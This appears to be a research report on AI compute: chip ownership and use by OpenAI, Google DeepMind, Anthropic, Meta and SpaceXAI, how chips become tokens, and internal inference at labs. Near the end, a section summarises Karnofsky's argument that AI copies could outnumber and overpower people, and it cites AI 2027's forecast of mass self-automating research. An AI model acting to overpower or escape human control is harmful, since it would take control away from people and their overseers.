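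No register of AI chips exists, so these shares are estimated from sales. Epoch AI divides each chip maker's revenue by its average prices to get the number of chips sold, then assigns the chips to buyers. The assignment is simple for TPUs, which it credits to Google, and for Trainium chips, which it credits to Amazon. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and doesn't publish what each one buys. It does disclose that the largest cloud companies bring in about half of its data-centre revenue.

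Epoch AI relies on outside analysts to divide that half. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, or a little over a fifth of its data-centre revenue. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's AI chips in 2024 and Meta bought 224,000. Epoch AI then compares the results with the companies' capital spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta had kept buying 11% of Nvidia's data-centre output in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's capital spending in a year when Meta was building AI data centres as fast as it could. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13%.

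A single disclosure can still change these estimates substantially. In March 2026, after Amazon revealed how many Trainium2 chips it had, Epoch AI cut its estimate from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million, according to the *Changelog* (2026) for its sales data. Each chip is rated at about two-thirds of an H100, so the correction removed some 700,000 H100-equivalents, more than all of xAI was using. A month later, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) for the ownership data recorded an error that had inflated the world total by about a million. An error of that size changes a 71% share by about three points.

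The 71% is also easy to confuse with a similar figure for where chips are located. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Those shares come from customs records and show where the chips are, regardless of who owns them.

### Who uses them

A hyperscaler can rent its chips to other companies, give them to its own AI lab, or run them for products such as search and advertising. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* says that the order of these three uses by size is unclear. Estimating use therefore takes separate evidence for each developer, and in September 2026 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) published figures for five of them:

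| Developer | Chips in use, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the AI divisions of Google and Meta. The figures include chips used for research and training as well as for inference, which took about half of OpenAI's computing power in 2025. They also count every chip available to a developer, including idle ones.

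OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much, given how far the two ranges overlap. Its lead over Anthropic is much safer.

#### From 1.9 gigawatts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents

Of the five, only OpenAI has published its capacity over several years. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the 2025 figure into chips as follows.

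1. Decide what the 1.9 gigawatts covers. It could be the power drawn by the computing equipment alone or by the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives the first reading a 90% chance. After small allowances for rounding and error, its median for the equipment is 1,950 megawatts.
2. Work out what a megawatt can run. An H100 with its share of the server and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, draws about 2,090 watts but has the rated speed of 2.53 H100s. A megawatt of GB200s is therefore worth about 1,210 H100-equivalents.
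3. Estimate the mixture. OpenAI rents most of its chips on contracts lasting several years, so Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions matched what Nvidia was selling at the time and that the older chips stayed in use. This gives roughly three chips of the H100's generation for every two Blackwells, plus some older and weaker ones. The average comes to about 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt.
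4. Multiply. 1,950 megawatts at 890 each is about 1.74 million.

The first step is probably the most doubtful. If OpenAI was quoting the power of whole buildings, the estimate could be up to 30% lower. OpenAI's reported spending of $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025 provides a good check. Dividing its estimated rate of spending at the end of the year by typical rental prices gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The two methods share almost no data, so their agreement is some evidence for the estimate. They agree less well for the end of 2024, when the power method gives 384,000 and the spending method gives 506,000.

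Anthropic's figure has a weaker source, a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Epoch AI assumes that about half of this power went to Trainium2 chips, which have less rated computing power per megawatt than Nvidia's or Google's, and estimates a total of 1.19 million H100-equivalents. Spending suggests a wider gap between the two companies. Anthropic's cloud bill for 2025 was 42% of OpenAI's, while its reported power capacity was 74% of OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, and it probably pays less for each one, which could explain the difference. Amazon's Indiana campus, built for Anthropic, alone held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, which makes a total above a million plausible.

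#### How Google divides its fleet

Google's estimate has the opposite problem. The size of its fleet is fairly well known, but how Google divides it is not. Epoch AI starts with 3.73 million H100-equivalents of TPUs and 1.23 million of Nvidia chips. It then subtracts the chips that were probably still waiting to be installed, which leaves 3.42 million H100-equivalents in operation.

Google's finance chief has said that about half of the company's machine-learning capacity serves Google Cloud. That half includes businesses' use of Gemini, which belongs in DeepMind's total, and rentals to companies such as Anthropic, which don't. The other half includes DeepMind's research, the Gemini app and AI summaries in search, but also advertising, maps and translation. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and its models take 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the internal half:

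0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%

46% of 3.42 million is about 1.58 million. This estimate depends almost entirely on the two guesses. At the low end of Epoch AI's ranges (20% and 40%), DeepMind would have about 1.0 million, fewer than Anthropic. At the high end (61% and 81%), it would have 2.4 million, more than the top of OpenAI's range.

The outside evidence is inconclusive. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training and research used about 40% of all Google's computing power. If that is right, and half of the total goes to the cloud business, only 10% is left for the Gemini app, search summaries, advertising and everything else, which seems too little. In Alphabet's accounts, a budget line that consists mostly of shared AI research came to $16.8 billion in 2025. That is nearly 90% of OpenAI's research spending, and Google pays much less for each unit of computing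 power because it designs its own chips, so DeepMind could easily have had a million H100-equivalents for research alone. But the line also covers salaries, legal costs and philanthropy, and Alphabet doesn't publish the split.

Meta's figure depends on a similar guess, that its AI lab gets about half of the company's working chips. SpaceXAI's is the most solid of the five, since nearly all of its chips were at two sites in Memphis that SpaceX describes in its securities filings. (Epoch AI's current documentation puts it slightly higher, at 635,000, to allow for the chance that part of a new building was already running.)

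### The five developers' share of operating chips

Buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but not all of them were running yet. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers the hardware, often to a company that assembles servers, and the chips may not start running in a data centre until weeks or months later. This delay matters because AI chip sales were growing so fast that about a fifth of all the computing power ever sold had been delivered in the last three months of the year. Epoch AI therefore estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running if installation takes one quarter, and 12 million if it takes two.

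| | Share of 16 million | Share of 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 38% | 51% |
| Top three | 28% | 38% |

The second column is somewhat too high because a longer delay also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. The estimates for their labs already assume a delay of about one quarter. OpenAI's and Anthropic's estimates barely change because they are based on the power of working data centres. If Google and Meta's operating fractions are at the bottom of Epoch AI's ranges, DeepMind falls to about 1.26 million and Meta's lab to 0.84 million, and the five developers have 47% of the 12 million. In either case, counting the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own customers could add a few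 percentage points.

Measured by who owns the chips, the largest share is about 25% and the top three have at least 48%. Measured by who uses them, the largest share is 11% to 15% and the top three have 28% to 38%. The gap exists mainly because Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle rent so much of what they own to other companies. The ownership shares also include chips not yet installed, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

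Use was becoming more concentrated, though. Epoch AI's estimates for the same five developers at the end of 2024 total 1.46 million H100-equivalents, so their combined computing power grew 4.2-fold in 2025 while the world's stock roughly tripled. If their share was 38% at the end of 2025, it was about 27% a year earlier. The 2024 estimates for DeepMind and Meta are very rough, but OpenAI's computing power, which is better documented, grew even faster, about 4.5-fold.

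### What the other chips do

The five developers left 9.9 million of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation for everyone else. Some of these ran recommender systems, the models that choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see. Meta credits recommender systems with much of its growth in use and revenue, and analysts guessed in mid-2025 that these systems used 50% to 60% of its chips. Epoch AI's median estimates imply about 0.8 million H100-equivalents for Meta's core business and 0.7 million for Google's advertising, maps and other internal uses, together about 10% of those operating worldwide.

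Much of that is inference, since a trained model produces recommendations whenever somebody opens Instagram. But those recommendations don't appear in anyone's token count, and neither do most outputs of biology or robotics models. This is one reason three companies could be processing more than half of the world's tokens while the three largest developers were using less than 40% of its chips.

Subtracting Meta's and Google's internal uses leaves about 8.3 million H100-equivalents without a breakdown, just over half of the operating stock. Microsoft's copies of OpenAI's models could account for up to 0.4 million, and Chinese companies owned roughly a million, though some of those may not have been installed. The rest probably went to smaller developers, companies running open-weight models, image and video generation, and scientific work.

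Some of these users may be large. Epoch AI says it knows little about the size of Microsoft's and Amazon's own AI labs. If one of them had a million H100-equivalents, it would have tied with Meta's lab.

### How chips become tokens

Turning a share of chips into a share of tokens requires an estimate of how many tokens a chip can produce. Epoch AI calculated this for a rack of 72 GB200 chips running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model with a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. In its base case, each user sends an 8,000-token prompt and receives a 1,000-token answer.

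The rack processes the whole prompt at once, a stage that engineers call prefill. At two calculations per active parameter, each token needs 64 billion calculations and the prompt needs about 510 trillion. The rack is rated at 720 quadrillion calculations a second, so this takes about 0.7 milliseconds. Relating each token to the ones before it brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

Writing the answer, called decode, is slower because the model produces one token at a time, and the chips fetch the model's parameters from memory for every new token. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes a second, so each fetch takes 0.87 milliseconds. A thousand tokens take 868 milliseconds, and the chips' arithmetic units are idle for nearly all of that time.

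Hosts deal with this by batching, which means answering many users together. Once the parameters have arrived, the chips can use them to calculate the next token for everyone in the batch. Over a whole answer, each additional user adds only about 0.5 milliseconds of memory time, for fetching the stored results of that user's own prompt, and about 1.5 milliseconds of calculation. The rack can also read new prompts while it waits for memory, so the total time is whichever of the two is longer. For a batch of *B* users:

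time in milliseconds = the larger of (869 + 0.5*B*) and 1.5*B*

output tokens per second = 1,000 × *B* ÷ time in seconds

| Users in the batch | Memory time (ms) | Calculation time (ms) | Tokens a second, whole rack | Tokens a second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 919 | 150 | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 1,000 | 1,369 | 1,500 | 667,000 | 667 |
| 2,000 | 1,869 | 3,000 | 667,000 | 333 |

Going from 100 users to 1,000 makes the rack about six times as productive. Beyond 869 users, where the two times are equal, a larger batch makes everyone wait longer without increasing the rack's output.

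Batching can therefore make token shares very different from chip shares. Suppose two hosts have one rack each, and one serves 100 users at a time while the other serves 1,000. Each has half of the chips, but the busier host produces 86% of the tokens. This gives popular services a limited advantage. A host needs fewer than 900 simultaneous users per rack to get the full benefit of batching, so a medium-sized company with a few well-filled racks would do as well per chip as Google. The advantage is mainly over companies that run a model on their own hardware for their own staff, because that hardware may be almost idle at night.

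The rack can serve fewer users when prompts are longer, because the work of relating tokens to one another grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 25,000 tokens, the limit is about 130 users.

Real racks are slower than this. Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of a nearly identical model and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated calculation speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and that each step took a further 5 milliseconds. It also allowed for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them together. Its final estimate for a GB200 rack is about 400,000 output tokens a second. Most of the tests used far fewer than 72 chips, so the full-rack estimate is partly extrapolated.

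### The world's serving capacity

Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks by the end of 2025, along with 21,000 of the newer GB300, if all of these chips went into 72-chip racks. Together they made up roughly 40% of the world's rated AI computing power. Epoch AI calculated what they could produce if every one of them ran Kimi K2.6 all the time. The last column adds the input:

| Prompt and answer length (tokens) | Output tokens a second | Input and output tokens a second |
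|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 180 billion |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 156 billion |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 65 billion |

Output falls 40-fold from the first row to the last, but the total number of tokens falls less than threefold. With long prompts, most of the chips' capacity goes to processing input. The last row probably understates how many tokens the chips can serve for AI agents, because Epoch AI treats each request as new, while most of an agent's input is cached.

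These capacities are far above any measured use. Epoch AI compares Exponential View's world total, about 5.14 billion tokens a second, with the capacities for output. But a count of tokens processed presumably includes input. If so, the total should be compared with the last column, and it is 3% of capacity with short prompts and 8% with the longest ones.

That doesn't mean more than 90% of the chips were idle. Many of them were doing research or training, and some were still in boxes. Others ran models larger than Kimi K2.6, and hosts need spare capacity for the busiest hours. The token total may also be too low. The model is useful for setting a ceiling and showing what affects output per chip. But nobody could work out OpenAI's share of the world's tokens from its 1.74 million H100-equivalents without knowing how large its models are, how long its customers' prompts are and how full its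 batches are.

Epoch AI expects the ceiling to rise about 3.4-fold a year for a model of fixed size. The world's rated calculation speed was growing 3.4-fold a year and its memory speed 4.1-fold, and in the long run the slower of the two sets the limit. At that rate, if a company with 20% of the world's serving capacity only doubled its capacity in a year, its share would fall to about 12%.

Li's later estimate that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year suggests that 3.4 may be too low for the fastest-growing kind of use. Measurements of single racks show how this can happen. SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* reports that a GB300 rack running DeepSeek V4 Pro produces up to 2.83 times the output of a GB200 rack. The GB300's memory is no faster, and its rated speed is only 1.5 times as high for 4-bit calculations, the low-precision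 kind used in these comparisons. But it has more memory, so the model can be divided among the chips in a more efficient way that the older rack doesn't have room for. H100-equivalents are based on 8-bit calculations, for which the two chips have about the same rating, so both racks count as the same number of H100-equivalents. For this model, an H100-equivalent on the newer rack can therefore produce up to 2.83 times as much as one on the older rack. Epoch AI says that its conversions are most accurate for training.

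### Capacity in late 2026

No complete set of shares exists for late 2026, but several of the inputs have changed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You of Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the stock of chips at the end of 2025 is already a poor guide to the current stock.

The supply of Google's TPU chips has grown especially quickly. Broadcom, which supplies TPUs, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. These provided 2 million H100-equivalents of computing power, twice as much as in the second quarter and equal to more than half of Google's entire TPU fleet at the end of 2025. Some may not belong to Google, because Anthropic planned to buy large numbers of TPUs in 2026. Crediting every TPU to Google, as Epoch AI did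 for 2025, would now overstate Google's share of ownership.

SpaceX's two Memphis sites had grown to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents by the middle of the year. Leasing Colossus 1 to Anthropic left SpaceXAI with at most about 1.1 million of these. Google, the world's largest owner of AI chips, was due to rent another 280,000 or so from October. Without new construction, that would leave SpaceXAI with about 0.8 million, though Epoch AI expects Colossus 2 alone to reach 1.8 million by early 2027.

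Anthropic's spending suggests that it has been catching up with OpenAI. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, and that its spending was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI's president has testified that it would spend about $50 billion in 2026, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter.

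The number of chips that money buys is much less certain than it was in 2025. Google's lease from SpaceX costs $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour, while long contracts in the summer of 2025 cost around $1.50. If Anthropic had spent all of its $10 billion on rent, it could have rented about 3 million H100-equivalents at the 2025 price or 1 million at the SpaceX price. Most of its contracts probably fall between those prices, and OpenAI may pay more or less than Anthropic, so we can't tell from the spending figures which company now has more chips.

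## Accounting for inference inside the AI developers

AI developers run models for themselves as well as for customers. This internal inference brings in no revenue and seldom passes through a routing platform, so estimates based on revenue or routing data miss it. Chip counts include it but don't separate it from training. A rough calculation suggests it made up between 10% and 40% of all the inference OpenAI ran at the end of 2025. The range is wide mainly because nobody outside the company knows how much of its research consists of running models, and people can reasonably disagree about what to count.

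### Work that no customer buys

When an engineer at OpenAI asks Codex to fix a program, the request uses chips just as a customer's would. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI sets no limit on how much its staff use AI. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the median researcher was using over $600 of inference a day at API prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every eight-hour day worked by a person in the research organisation.

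Some teams use far more. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* describes a three-person team at OpenAI whose agents processed 603 billion tokens in 30 days. They averaged about 79,000 tokens per request, so most of the tokens were probably history that the agents were rereading. OpenAI covered the bill, so the tokens may appear in its API total even though they brought in no revenue.

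Suppose OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who each spent an average of $2,000 a day on coding agents in August. That would be $4 million a day, or 3% of the $137 million a day that OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. The true cost would be lower, because API prices include a margin. But Epoch AI found in October that researchers' spending on coding agents was doubling roughly every month. Five more doublings would raise that share from 3% to over 90%, so either the growth slows soon or OpenAI moves many chips from other work.

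Developers also run models to make training data. For example, a model might write fifty solutions to each of a million math problems, and a program might keep the correct ones to train a later model. Other internal inference comes from testing models before release or using models that never go on sale.

Tokens that one AI developer uses internally may have been bought from another. Epoch AI reports that Meta's staff used 60 trillion tokens a month, or about 24 million per employee per day. That is about 9% of the roughly 650 trillion a month that OpenAI's API was processing for all its customers, at the rate announced in March 2026, and 2% of Google's 3.2 quadrillion a month across all products. Meta's figure shows how much AI a large technology company's staff can use. But if these were Claude tokens, as Thompson's tally indicates, they were ordinary sales for Anthropic, so they add nothing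 to the inference that revenue data miss.

One developer's inference can also produce training data for another. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) mentions Anthropic's disclosure that the Chinese developer MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to help train its own models. Those exchanges ran on Anthropic's chips, so they count as Anthropic's inference even though they served MiniMax's research.

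### Practice attempts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a form of training, a model attempts problems and learns from the results. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a programming problem and writes 20,000 tokens in each. A program tests the answers, and 4 work. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like those 4 more likely and attempts like the other 12 less likely.

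While the model writes those 320,000 tokens, its parameters stay fixed and the chips do the same work they would do for a customer, so operationally this is inference. The developer's accountants record the cost as research and development, along with the rest of the training run.

How much of the run is inference also depends on the unit. By a common approximation, writing a token takes two calculations per parameter, and learning from it takes about six. The attempts therefore account for 25% of the calculations. But the chips spend much of their time waiting for memory while a model is writing. If they reach 5% of their rated speed while writing and 30% while learning, the attempts take 67% of the chip time. (Both speeds are invented, but Denain and Wu also assume that chips run well below their usual training speed during reinforcement learning, because so much of it is inference.)

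Whether to count practice attempts depends on what the share is for. They produce hardly any useful work, since the problems usually have known answers and nobody needs the sixteen programs, so an estimate of finished work should leave them out. But they should count towards an estimate of how many AIs a developer could put to work on its own research, because the developer could switch the same chips to that research.

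This can happen quickly. In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted where researchers could run its Astra model, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. OpenAI says other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Those chips stayed within reinforcement learning, so this isn't direct evidence that a developer could switch them to running a workforce of agents just as fast, though it probably could for many of them.

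### How developers divide their computing power

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, with more going to research in 2024. Research took about $5 billion of OpenAI's reported $6.8 billion cloud bill in 2024, or roughly three-quarters. If these annual shares held at the end of each year, the number of chips serving customers grew almost ninefold during 2025, while the number doing research tripled.

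Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic still spent more on computing for research ($4.1 billion) than on inference for customers ($2.7 billion) in 2025, a split of 60% to 40%. The first figure comes from press reports and the second from a reported profit margin, so neither is as reliable as an audited figure.

"Research" here includes experiments, training data, basic research and unreleased models, as well as the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimated that those final runs took only 9.6% of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. None of the three companies has published how much of its other research spending went to running models.

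### What the models do for their developers

Anthropic has published the most about this. In June 2026, it reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code (The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*). By September, the figure was over 90% of code contributions, according to the securities filing covered in Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). These percentages measure who wrote the code, not how much it was worth or how much time engineers spent directing and checking the work.

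Research is harder to measure than code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models provided the ratings for that estimate, and people still supervised the work. Lenient grading is unlikely to account entirely for such a steep rise, but the 26% figure could easily be off by a lot. An earlier internal test compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web.

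Outside checks have not settled much. METR, a testing group, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In its review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey about AI use provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

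Estimates also differ on how much a productivity gain speeds up research. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would require a productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a roughly 40-fold speed-up of labour and guesses that fivefold would be enough.

At OpenAI, agents mostly write code, give technical help and monitor experiments. High-level planning was still a tiny part of their output in August 2026. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

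The most visible product of internal inference so far is mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, reported that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each.

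No customer paid for this work, and it may have used very little computing power. If the model averaged 100 million tokens per problem, which seems high, the total was 400 billion, less than Steinberger's three-person team used in a month. A developer's internal work can therefore matter a great deal even if it barely changes the developer's share of the world's tokens.

### A range for OpenAI at the end of 2025

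The available figures are good enough to put rough limits on a developer's internal inference:

1. Take the developer's total computing power, *T*.
2. Multiply by the research share, *r*, to get the computing power used for research. The remainder serves customers.
3. Choose a low and a high value for *f*, the part of research that consists of running models. The low value should treat practice attempts as training, and the high value should treat them as inference.
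4. Calculate internal inference as *T* × *r* × *f*.
5. Add the customers' part to get all inference, and divide internal inference by that total.

For OpenAI, *T* was about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and *r* was about 50%, so research and customers each had about 870,000. The range for *f* has to be a guess. Staff agents, data generation and testing might take 10% of research computing power, and adding practice attempts could plausibly bring that to 60%. The share is unlikely to be much higher, because final training runs and experiments also need chips for learning.

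| Part of research that runs models (*f*) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal inference (H100-equivalents) | 87,000 | 261,000 | 522,000 |
| All inference (H100-equivalents) | 957,000 | 1,131,000 | 1,392,000 |
| Internal part of all inference | 9% | 23% | 38% |

Internal inference thus occupied 0.5% to 3% of the 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide. The estimate could widen to between 50,000 and 790,000 H100-equivalents if *T* varies across Epoch AI's range (1.25 to 2.19 million) and the research share varies from 40% to 60%. The guess for *f* contributes a factor of six to that range and the other two inputs less than a factor of two each, so a developer that published *f* would remove most of the uncertainty.

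Including internal inference changes a developer's share only if its rivals do relatively more or less of it. We can see this by comparing OpenAI with Anthropic, which had about 1.19 million H100-equivalents, and applying Anthropic's 60% research share of spending to its chips:

| What counts as inference | OpenAI's share of the two |
|---|---|
| Customers only | 65% |
| Customers, plus 10% of research at both | 64% |
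| Customers, plus 60% of research at both | 61% |
| Customers, plus 10% of research at OpenAI and 60% at Anthropic | 51% |
| Customers, plus 60% of research at OpenAI and 10% at Anthropic | 72% |

Whether practice attempts count as inference hardly matters as long as both companies follow the same rule and do similar research. But combining one company's figure that includes them with another's that leaves them out could move the share by ten points or more.

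### The AI 2027 forecast

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from April 2025, is one of the few published projections of how a leading developer's use of its chips will change. It forecasts that by the end of 2027 such a company will have moved computing power away from outside customers and towards automating its own research. This forecast includes the million copies of a superintelligent system described earlier, running on 6% of the company's chips.

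The forecast of total computing power has held up well so far. It projected that the world's stock would grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, which implies about 19 million at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for that date is about 20 million. The forecast also projected that the leading company's share would reach 15% to 20% by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 10% to 15% of operating chips at the end of 2025.

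The projected shift away from customers had not begun by the end of 2025. Customers' share of OpenAI's computing power instead rose from about a quarter to a half that year. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of computing cost then tripled in the first half of 2026, which may mean it was also moving chips to customer use. The forecast could still be right, because it allows another year for the shift and developers can reassign chips quickly.

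The 6% for AI researchers looks closer to reality. In one week of July 2026, AI-driven work took about 12% of Anthropic's research computing power, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If research still had 60% of the company's chips, that was about 7% of its total computing power. But the 12% may include experiments that Claude launched as well as running Claude itself, so the 7% may not measure the same thing as the 6%.

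The agents did far less work than in the forecast, where the million copies do the work of 50 million people. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers in August 2026, their agents together ran for 6,200 workdays per human workday. Even if each agent worked ten times as fast as a person, they would have done the work of 62,000 people, about 1/800 of the forecast, and they still needed frequent help.

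## What ties inference to training and what separates them

If every developer ran models in proportion to how much it trained them, a ranking by training would also be a ranking by inference. Training and inference are linked partly because the same chips can do both and customers' payments help finance the next model. They are separated by other factors, most obviously that anyone with enough chips can run a published model without having trained anything.

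### Running copies on the training chips

Training a large model takes vastly more computation than running one copy of it, so a developer that keeps its chips after training can run a great many copies. Holden Karnofsky set out a well-known version of this argument in 2022, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on the blog Cold Takes. He imagined an AI that could do more or less any intellectual work a person can do remotely, and took his numbers from a forecasting report by Ajeya Cotra. Training this AI takes 10³⁰ calculations, and running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second:

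10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computation used for training could run some 300 million copies for a year each, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. Karnofsky expected the copies to earn money that would pay for more chips and more copies. He worried that AIs could outnumber and overpower people, but the arithmetic also applies to one company's share of the world's AI work.

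The number of copies of a model that can run at once on the chips used to train it depends on how long training took. If it took a year, the chips could run about 300 million copies. If it took 90 days, the developer must have had about four times as many chips, enough for 1.3 billion copies. The real numbers would be lower, because chips do fewer calculations per second when serving a model than when training one.

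The numbers are much smaller for today's models. Learning from a token takes about three times as much computation as processing one at inference, so a developer that trains a model on 10 trillion tokens could use the same amount of computation to process 30 trillion tokens at inference. At 240,000 to 8 million tokens per human working day, the range in Epoch AI's digital-worker estimate, that equals 15,000 to 500,000 years of human work. This is a year's work by a large company's workforce, but at most about 1/600 of Karnofsky's figure. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the AI chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models, so Karnofsky's single developer would need more capacity than all of those chips provide.

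Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes a more modest version of the argument in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He expects that the resources used to train a powerful model will be able to run millions of copies of it, each at 10 to 100 times human speed.

The end of a training run may free fewer chips than the argument suggests. Final training runs accounted for only about 7% of OpenAI's cloud spending in 2024. If all of that went on a single three-month run, the run would have occupied about 28% of a fleet of constant size. A developer that rented chips only for the run would have to return them, and one that kept its chips might prefer to use them for research. AI 2027 forecasts that a leading company in 2027 will devote 35% of its computing power to experiments and 20% to generating training data, with smaller shares for training runs and outside customers.

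### Why a developer might spend similar amounts on both

Ege Erdil's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, from Epoch AI, gives a different reason to expect a connection. A developer can often get the same quality of answer either by training a model more or by using more computation on each answer. Suppose it uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training lets it use a tenth as much inference, it can use 10 units for each and get the same quality with 20 units in total instead of 101.

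The best split follows from asking when a further small change would save nothing. Suppose 1% more training allows *k*% less inference. At the best split, the extra training costs exactly as much as the inference it saves:

1% of training = *k*% of inference, so training = *k* × inference

If *k* is 1, the developer should spend equally on training and inference. If *k* is 2 and it spends 150 units on each, adding 1.5 units of training saves 3 units of inference, so it should add more training. At 200 units of training and 100 of inference, adding 2 units of training saves only 2 units of inference, so there is no further net saving.

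Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* lists several ways to make this trade. A developer can train a small model on more data than would normally be efficient, so that every later answer takes less compute. To trade the other way, it can have a less-trained model attempt a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Erdil's article includes estimates of how far such trades can go. Extra training data can cut inference compute by a factor of 5 in exchange for about 16 times the training compute, which gives a *k* of about 0.6. Repeated attempts give a *k* of about 2 when checking them takes little compute. If those averages hold for small changes too, training should take between 37% and 67% of the total.

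That range is narrow for one company, but two companies within it can have very different shares of inference even if they spend the same amount on training. Suppose two developers each spend 100 units on training, which is 37% of the first developer's total and 67% of the second's. The first then spends 170 units on inference and the second about 50, so the first has 77% of their combined inference.

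The argument also depends on some strong assumptions. The developer has to know in advance how much people will use the model, and it must still have ways to trade training compute against inference compute. Erdil thinks his conclusion is most likely to fail on the second assumption, since inference could dominate because nobody knows how to reduce it any further. Most importantly, the same company has to pay for both training and inference. When a company hosts somebody else's open-weight model, the developer pays for the training and the host pays for the inference.

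OpenAI's spending in 2024 fits the looser version of the claim, that neither cost should be ten times the other. The company spent about $1.8 billion on inference for customers and about $0.5 billion on final training runs, a ratio of nearly four. Its even split between inference and research in 2025 seems a closer match, but the research half includes experiments that Erdil's calculation leaves out.

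### Keeping the weights and earning the revenue

A developer that keeps its model's parameters (weights) private decides who can host the model, but keeping them private doesn't bring in customers. xAI kept its best models closed and still leased its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, which suggests that xAI could spare a good part of its computing capacity.

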